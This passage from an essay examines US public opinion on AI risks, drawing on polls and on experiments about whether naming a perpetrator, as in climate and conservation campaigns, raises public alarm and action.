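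Congressional staffers also saw little demand for action. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers in spring which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. These guesses about voters can affect which bills members of Congress spend time on.

A low rank could mean that people feel little alarm about AI, but there are at least two other explanations.

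People expect AI to hurt the country more than it hurts them. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In the ABC poll, too, more people thought AI was bad for society (57%) than thought it was bad for them personally (49%).

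The other explanation is that neither party offers much to voters who worry about AI. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted more on thirteen issues. On AI, 49% trusted neither, the largest share for any issue. The next largest was 41%, on reducing corruption, and the share on the economy was 29%. AP-NORC's figure for AI was lower, at 39%. Voters who fear AI but think both parties would handle it badly have a good reason to vote on another issue, such as food prices.

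### Worry and anger

Researchers at Rutgers University have asked people directly about their emotions toward AI through the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project they lead. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in summer 2026. The share who said they were angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

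With about 5,000 people in each survey, an 11-point rise is far too large to be due to chance. But the survey used an online panel of the kind that Roser excludes, so the true share of angry Americans could be well above or below 30%. If similar people took part both times, the estimate of the rise is more reliable than the 30% figure.

Worry was more common than anger, as one would expect if AI has no clear perpetrator or if most of the harm hasn't happened yet. People can worry about next year's layoffs, but they have nobody to be angry with until the layoffs occur. A worker might be angry with the software, the company that built it, or an employer who requires its use. Among employed Americans, 31% said their job required them to use AI.

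#### The algorithmic outrage deficit

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues report eight studies about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. The studies held the harm constant and varied whether a person or an algorithm made the decisions. People were less outraged when the algorithm discriminated, an effect the researchers call the algorithmic outrage deficit, and were less inclined to hold the company responsible.

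Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates because they are less ready to assume that software is prejudiced than that a man who keeps rejecting female job applicants is. Companies also gained less credit for reducing inequality if an algorithm, rather than a person, had done it.

This resembles Ames and Fiske's story of the chief executive. The women lose the same jobs in both versions, and anger falls when the apparent motive disappears. It also suggests that AI could remove perpetrators from harms that used to have them. In the food example, if a buyer cancels a farmer's contract out of spite, the farmer will be furious with the buyer and perhaps with the distributor. If software cancels it, the farmer loses the same income but may blame both of them less. As managers hand more decisions to software, the public could become less angry about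 each bad one.

But the deficit is relative to human discrimination, and people may still be very angry when an algorithm discriminates. It also concerns anger at past wrongs, which may be a poor guide to what people want to prevent. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier operation. About half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wanted AI to have no role. People may therefore object strongly to letting software make a decision and still react calmly to what it decides.

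### How likely and how bad

Few polls separate how bad people think an AI harm would be from how likely they think it is. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers to rate severity and likelihood separately for 18 scenarios, ranging from bias and financial instability to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilization.

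Both groups considered existential risks much less likely than the economic and ethical ones, but much more damaging. Voters thought the risks in general were more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. In Germany, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the public saw more risk in AI than academic experts did.

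Compared with the researchers, voters were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons. This fits the idea that intent adds to alarm. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that terrorism may simply be an emotive and familiar subject, and point out that AI researchers may have reasons to play down risks they are helping to create. Only 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited took part. The survey is also old for this subject, and many voters have probably changed their minds since.

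The October ABC poll asked people which dangers they considered a "high risk" as AI grows:

| Danger | Share who called it a high risk | Who or what might people blame? |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | The AI, or criminals who use it |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% | Employers and AI companies |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | Nobody obvious |
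| More economic inequality | 54% | Nobody obvious, or the rich |
| Human extinction | 33% | Depends on how it happens |

Hacking, the risk that sounds most like the work of an agent, ranked first. But the risk to people's ability to make their own decisions ranked close behind the risk to jobs, although people would lose that ability gradually and through their own choices. Majorities of both parties rated this risk as high, as did 67% of people under 50. This is the best evidence from the polls that Americans can take a diffuse AI harm seriously.

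The pollsters named the danger for respondents, so someone who agreed that dependence on AI is a high risk may never have thought about it before and may soon forget it. Respondents may also have pictured a student who can't write an essay without a chatbot, which is nearer and more familiar than a country that can't run its food supply without AI.

Extinction came last, but that doesn't show it alarms people least. Respondents may have taken "high risk" to mean "likely", and the voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues also thought existential risks were relatively unlikely. A low likelihood would not by itself justify ignoring these risks. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone in a world of 8 billion people, the expected death toll would be 80 million.

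### Extinction and lost jobs

So far, stories about a machine that kills everyone seem to move people less than stories about layoffs, even though the machine is a clearer villain. This suggests that having a villain is not what matters most.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom, published in 2025. They found that talk of extinction doesn't distract people from present harms, and they also compared how much people worried about each. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe, but they remained much more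 worried about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs, even though a biased algorithm has no villain in the way that a rebellious machine does.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found the same order, with jobs and children first and existential risk last. The four authors come from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. They wrote the paper openly to help mobilize the public, and they recommend the messages that did best in their test. This isn't a reason to reject the result, which agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's, but the result would be more convincing from a team that wasn't campaigning.

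Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a public statement about the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with AI chatbots. Nobody had intended those deaths, so intent wasn't necessary to get people's attention. But the stories had identifiable victims and a company that parents could blame, and they were about something every parent fears.

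#### An audience that came to listen

Longer arguments about extinction can persuade at least some people. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin interviewed him on stage and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the hour-long event.

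Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in large steps. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it.

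This audience was far from typical, since people who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably already worried. AI researchers gave a median answer of only 5% to a similar question in 2023. Some people may also have given higher answers because the speaker had in effect just asked for them. The result is compatible with that of Trippenbach and colleagues, since a short campaign message can't spend an hour answering objections as a speaker can.

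Before one event, 93% of the audience agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. Agreeing doesn't require ranking AI above any other issue, which may explain why so many voters agree even though AI ranks low in election polls.

#### Nearness or blame

The simplest explanation is that nearness matters more than agency. People know someone who has lost a job, and many have children, but nobody has experienced human extinction. This explanation is consistent with Gilbert's theory, because nearness is one of his four features, but it counts against the idea that a visible agent is enough to make a distant danger frightening.

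But people may see a perpetrator behind job losses. In a May 2026 poll, 78% of respondents said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers (CBS News, 2026). The same share said these companies and developers were trying to encourage its use to give themselves more power, so at least 56% must have said both. On this view, layoffs are something AI companies and developers want, not a side effect of competition.

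Respondents to the same poll didn't necessarily see the companies as villains. 71% thought the companies were trying to promote scientific and medical advances, and 68% thought they were trying to make tasks easier. People can believe this and also believe that the companies want to replace their staff. Still, Quinnipiac found in September that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people would probably blame them for lost jobs.

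Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. This suggests that people fear human perpetrators more than machines, perhaps because humans have harmed one another before. However, the poll didn't offer competition between companies as an answer.

Messages about jobs may do well because the harm is near, because people see someone to blame, or because they think the harm is likely. Messages about children are similarly ambiguous, since a parent can worry about a chatbot both because a child uses it every evening and because a company makes money from it. Hoes and Gilardi's result on biased algorithms is somewhat better evidence that nearness matters, although people can also blame an algorithm's owner.

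None of these studies varies only whether an AI catastrophe has an agent behind it. The experiment proposed earlier, on a month without food deliveries, would come close if the saboteurs were replaced with an AI system that planned the shortage.

### From opinion to action

Support for regulating AI is very broad. In September, 86% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On another question, which offered four policies on the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down, the most popular option, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

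People gave up nothing by answering this way, though. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development but not a higher price, whereas climate pollsters have often asked about an extra monthly charge. As in the food example, people might stop supporting a rule if it raised prices.

People seem less alarmed in how they use AI. According to a Rutgers report, 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool by summer 2026, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Almost half of the daily users (48%) said they were worried about AI. Katherine Ognyanova, who helped write the report, said people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Many people who worry about the climate keep driving for the same reasons, and a worker whose employer requires AI can't easily give it up.

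Public opposition to AI is strongest and most practical when it concerns data centres, which people can try to stop by going to a planning meeting. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, and 48% were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

The ABC poll offers a rough test of how much nearness adds to opposition. According to the full story carried by WKJC (2026), a Michigan radio station, 66% of respondents opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and 72% opposed one in their own community. Nearness therefore added only six points, perhaps because most people were already opposed. Urban residents, who are much less likely to get a data centre nearby, were nearly as opposed to a local one (69%) as rural residents (78%).

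People can oppose data centres because of electricity bills, noise or water use without thinking about who will make decisions in twenty years. Blocking enough data centres could still slow the spread of AI. But the distributors in the food example could let software choose their suppliers even if the data centre were in another country.

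## Effects of naming a perpetrator

If people feel less alarm because a danger has no perpetrator, naming one should alarm them more. This is easier to test than Gilbert's comparison of terrorism with climate change, because researchers can keep the danger the same and change only what they tell people about its cause. Some researchers who have done this also measured what people did with real money.

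### Poachers

Shreedhar and Mourato (2018), in *Seeing red, but acting green*, showed people in a London laboratory short films about lions, bats, or both animals in the African savanna. Each film had two versions, identical except that one had an extra photograph and line of commentary about illegal hunting. After the film, 377 people decided how to divide £25 between themselves and a wildlife charity. The researchers carried out the decision of one randomly chosen person in each session.

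People who saw the version with hunters gave about £2 more on average, a considerable increase given that average gifts after the version without them ranged from £6.32 to £9.46, depending on the animals. The hunters didn't make people more likely to give, but donors gave more. Another 177 people watched the films and rated their emotions without being asked for money. The version with hunters made them angrier, sadder and more sympathetic.

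Naming a perpetrator can increase both anger and donations, as Gilbert would expect. But Shreedhar and Mourato measured the two in different people, so they can't show that the anger caused the donations. The other version of the film gave no cause at all, rather than a natural one, so people may have given more because they had learned of a specific threat that a charity could fight. Another group also learned about the hunters and was offered public recognition for donating. This group did not give significantly more than people who had heard nothing about hunting, which makes the £2 less certain.

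Poachers also kill animals on purpose, so the films show what happens when people learn of a real villain. Climate change and diffuse AI harm may not have one.

### A loss with two possible causes

Climate scientists can now estimate how much more likely human emissions made a particular heatwave or flood. *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events* (Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting, 2025) examines whether learning such information after a disaster changes what people do next.

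In one experiment, 3,031 people played two rounds of an online game, each round with a different partner. Each player chose between a cautious option worth $1 and a risky one worth $3. If both partners chose the risky option, both got nothing. They also got nothing if the computer drew a red ball from an urn with 40 red balls and 60 green ones. A player who took the risk and ended up with nothing couldn't tell whether the partner's choice or the draw was the cause.

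The researchers told some of these players the cause and left others in the dark. The information was useless for the second round, which had a new partner and a new draw. It still made a difference:

| What players learned about their loss | Share who switched to the cautious option |
|---|---|
| Both partners had taken the risk | 45% |
| Nothing | 32% |
| Both causes had occurred at once | 34% |
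| The ball was red | 24% |

The gap between the human cause and the natural one is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it could matter a great deal in practice. Suppose that two players who have just lost through their partners' choices meet in the next round. If they weren't told the cause, 70% of such players take the risk again, so both take it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The ball is green in 60% of those cases, so their choices alone ruin them in about 29% of rounds. If they know the cause, only 55% take the risk again, and the figure falls to about 18%.

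A human cause changed the players' behaviour even though nobody in the game intended harm and they only wanted $3. This is encouraging for efforts to prevent harms that build up from many people's choices. The result is also consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that people take losses from economic growth almost as seriously as losses from crime.

But responsibility is unusually clear in the game. A player who had lost this way was half of the cause and could remove the human risk by switching, whereas a driver who gives up a car has no noticeable effect on the climate. Diekert and colleagues also point out that their players had no reason to doubt what they were told. And when both causes had occurred at once, naming them made no difference. Most real weather disasters are closer to that case. For example, the Chinese heatwave of July 2023 was a once-in-five-years event with climate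 change and would have been a once-in-250-years event without it, so there is still a small chance that it would have happened anyway.

Many players wanted to know the cause even when they could no longer use the information. After the final round, players who had taken the risk and lost bid an average of 9 cents, out of a maximum of 50, to find out.

### Guilt

The players who became more cautious had learned that they were partly to blame. Markowitz and Shariff warned that telling people this can backfire, because people who feel accused defend themselves instead of changing.

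None of the six strategies they recommended involves naming a perpetrator. They advised campaigners to appeal to moral values already held across the political spectrum, and to stress the burdens that people today place on future generations. Campaigners should use hope, pride and gratitude instead of guilt, shame and anxiety, and be wary of promoting climate action as good business. They should also help people identify with future generations and with people in other countries, and point out that others are already acting. Stressing burdens comes closest to naming a perpetrator, but it assigns responsibility to everyone alive today.

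*Collective responsibility amplifies mitigation behaviors* (2016) supports the warning about guilt. Participants wrote a paragraph about how they personally cause climate change, how it is caused in general, or their daily routine. They then chose how much of a possible $100 prize to give to climate work. Writing about their own part made no significant difference. Writing about the general causes raised donations by about 7% among members of an environmental group and by about 50% among the general public, although the second result was only borderline significant when compared with the daily-routine group.

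The instructions for the general essay mentioned cars, planes and heating, without blaming anyone in particular. So people can give more after thinking about a harm that has countless contributors and no villain to be angry with.

Guilt may motivate people more when they share it. *Collective Guilt Mediates the Effect of Beliefs about Global Warming on Willingness* found that people felt more guilt about Americans' emissions when they believed that humans were causing global warming and that its effects would be minor. This guilt helped explain why they said they were more willing to save energy and pay green taxes, though they reported only their willingness, not what they did. Perhaps people can bear to feel guilty about damage they can still repair. If so, a campaign that blames people for global warming would weaken their guilt by also warning of catastrophe.

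### Villains in climate stories

Campaigners can avoid making their audience feel guilty by blaming somebody else. In *Virality*, Gehring and Grigoletto (2025) studied 1.15 million American tweets about climate policy from 2010 to 2021. They sorted the people and groups mentioned into heroes, villains, victims and neutral characters. Casting someone as a hero increased a tweet's spread by 56%, and casting someone as a villain increased it by 152%.

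The researchers then ran online experiments to see whether such stories persuade people. Reading one changed people's opinion of the character but not their support for specific policies. It also improved their memory of the characters but not of the facts. A villain therefore attracts attention, which helps when a danger is neglected, but one story about a wicked oil company may lower readers' opinion of the company without changing their opinion of a carbon tax. Real campaigns repeat their stories for years, however, and the experiments can't show the effect of that repetition.

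*Cultural Characters and Climate Change* (Jones, 2013) found a larger role for heroes. Jones gave about 1,500 Americans either a list of facts about climate change or one of three stories, each with its own heroes and villains. People who liked the hero more saw climate change as a greater threat, both to themselves and to society, and gave more support to the hero's solution. Jones assigned people to stories at random, but he couldn't assign how much they liked the hero, so the link may exist because people who were already worried warmed to a character who shared their worry.

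Evidence on the effects of blaming companies is more limited. In an experiment with 113 people, messages about plastic waste blamed either consumers or manufacturers. Blaming manufacturers did not significantly increase support for regulating them. Blaming consumers reduced support for rules that would hold consumers accountable, which looks like the defensive reaction that Markowitz and Shariff describe. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

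Dislike of big companies can even turn people against regulation. In a survey experiment on climate policy, this dislike increased opposition among people who had heard that large firms cope with new rules more easily than small ones. For example, someone who hates oil companies may oppose a carbon tax if they think it will help those companies drive smaller rivals out of business.

People may also refuse to pay for damage that they blame on a company. Shreedhar and Mourato cite earlier work by Brown and colleagues suggesting that the public may offer less to repair a loss caused by a corporation than one caused by nature, even though people usually offer more when humans are responsible. They may be just as alarmed but think that whoever did the damage should pay for it. That is a good reason to support a tax on polluters, but not to refuse all other measures.

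### Who gets excused

Naming a perpetrator can also excuse everyone else. In *The Social Life of Blame in the Anthropocene*, the anthropologist Peter Rudiak-Gould (2015) reviews how people around the world assign blame for climate change and argues that the same facts allow four kinds of answer: everyone is to blame, because nobody's emissions are zero; nobody is to blame, because no single person's emissions matter; some, such as the rich countries, are much more to blame than others; or the facts are so ambiguous that accusers can choose whichever culprit suits them.

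Many people choose a culprit that suits them. Norwegian villagers, whose country grew rich on oil, pointed to the United States' larger emissions. Officials in Trinidad and Tobago, which had the world's second-highest carbon dioxide emissions per person, preferred to describe their country as a small island threatened by the sea.

Climate change can become a scapegoat. After severe floods in England in 2000, officials were quick to blame it, and one geographer suspected they wanted to avoid questions about their own flood planning. Mexico's state oil company blamed rising seas for eroding a stretch of coast, while local fishermen blamed the company's offshore drilling.

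Blaming a distant culprit can also make people feel helpless. Among the Murik of Papua New Guinea, who were losing their coast to the sea, some villagers blamed melting ice, which they saw as natural, while those who blamed sorcery or neglected magic felt that something could be done. In the Marshall Islands, many people blame themselves along with everyone else, although their emissions per person are less than a tenth of Americans'. This self-blame is unfair, but it gives them something to do besides protesting against much larger countries.

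Rudiak-Gould concludes that blame should be judged by its consequences. An American president who blames the United States accepts a duty to act, but a Canadian prime minister who blames the United States may be avoiding one. Judging blame this way is useful for a campaign, although people often can't predict what an accusation will lead to.

### Blaming a company and changing the incentives

The Breakthrough Institute's *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* (2023) objects more fundamentally that blaming oil companies misidentifies the cause. Governments and state-owned companies hold about 80% of the world's oil reserves, and countries outside the mostly rich OECD used about 62% of fossil energy in 2019. Clean alternatives were also very expensive until recently. Wind power cost about $200 per megawatt-hour in 1990, four times its 2023 cost. On this view, if courts had bankrupted Exxon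 in 1990, people would have bought the same petrol from other suppliers.

The essay also describes oil companies as a villain that suits progressives, who already distrust large corporations. Conservatives may then hear the accusation as an attack from the other side and become less willing to listen. But blame didn't create this division alone. Jacquet (2017), in *Guilt and Shame in U.S. Climate Change Communication*, traces much of it to a campaign by companies to make the public doubt climate science. If she is right, environmentalists couldn't have kept the issue neutral just by not criticizing companies like Exxon.

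Removing one company would achieve little, so the objection about incentives is right on that point. But state ownership doesn't remove the perpetrators, because the officials who run a national oil company make decisions too. Companies also do more than meet demand. Supran and Oreskes (2021) found that ExxonMobil's language shifted responsibility for climate change onto consumers. The Breakthrough Institute itself accepts that companies sometimes obstruct climate policy and should be punished for it.

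Jacquet's distinction between guilt and shame helps explain how blaming a company could work. Guilt needs a conscience, so only individuals can feel it. Shame, as she uses the word, means exposing bad conduct to an audience, which campaigners can also do to a company. In 2008 Chevron put up advertisements in Washington in which ordinary people promised to use less energy. Activists later added the words "while Chevron pollutes", which shifted attention from individuals' energy use back to the producer.

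Her example of leaded petrol shows that focusing on producers can work. Governments changed the rules for the companies that made the petrol, without waiting for drivers to feel guilty about lead. Such rules can bind every producer, and they don't depend on any company being wicked. Shaming a single producer has neither advantage, unless it helps win support for the rules.

Two American lawsuits show why the choice of defendant matters. In 2008 residents of Kivalina, an Alaskan village threatened by erosion, sued 24 fossil fuel companies. The courts dismissed the case because global warming had too many causes to trace to those companies. In 2007 states and cities had won a case against the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate greenhouse gases, since the agency could make rules for many of the emitters even though it hadn't emitted the gases itself.

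### Laboratories as culprits

None of these studies concerned AI. If their results apply to it, a campaign against an AI laboratory or its chief executive would spread more widely than a warning about competition, and would lower people's opinion of the target more than it raised support for any particular law. It may also change few opinions, since most Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies and support independent safety standards.

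A campaign against a laboratory would also not target the companies that hand decisions over to AI. In the food example, shaming one distributor into resuming human checks on its large contracts would only send its customers to the other nineteen. Blaming the regulator for allowing unchecked contracts would make a duller story, but the regulator could require these checks at all twenty.
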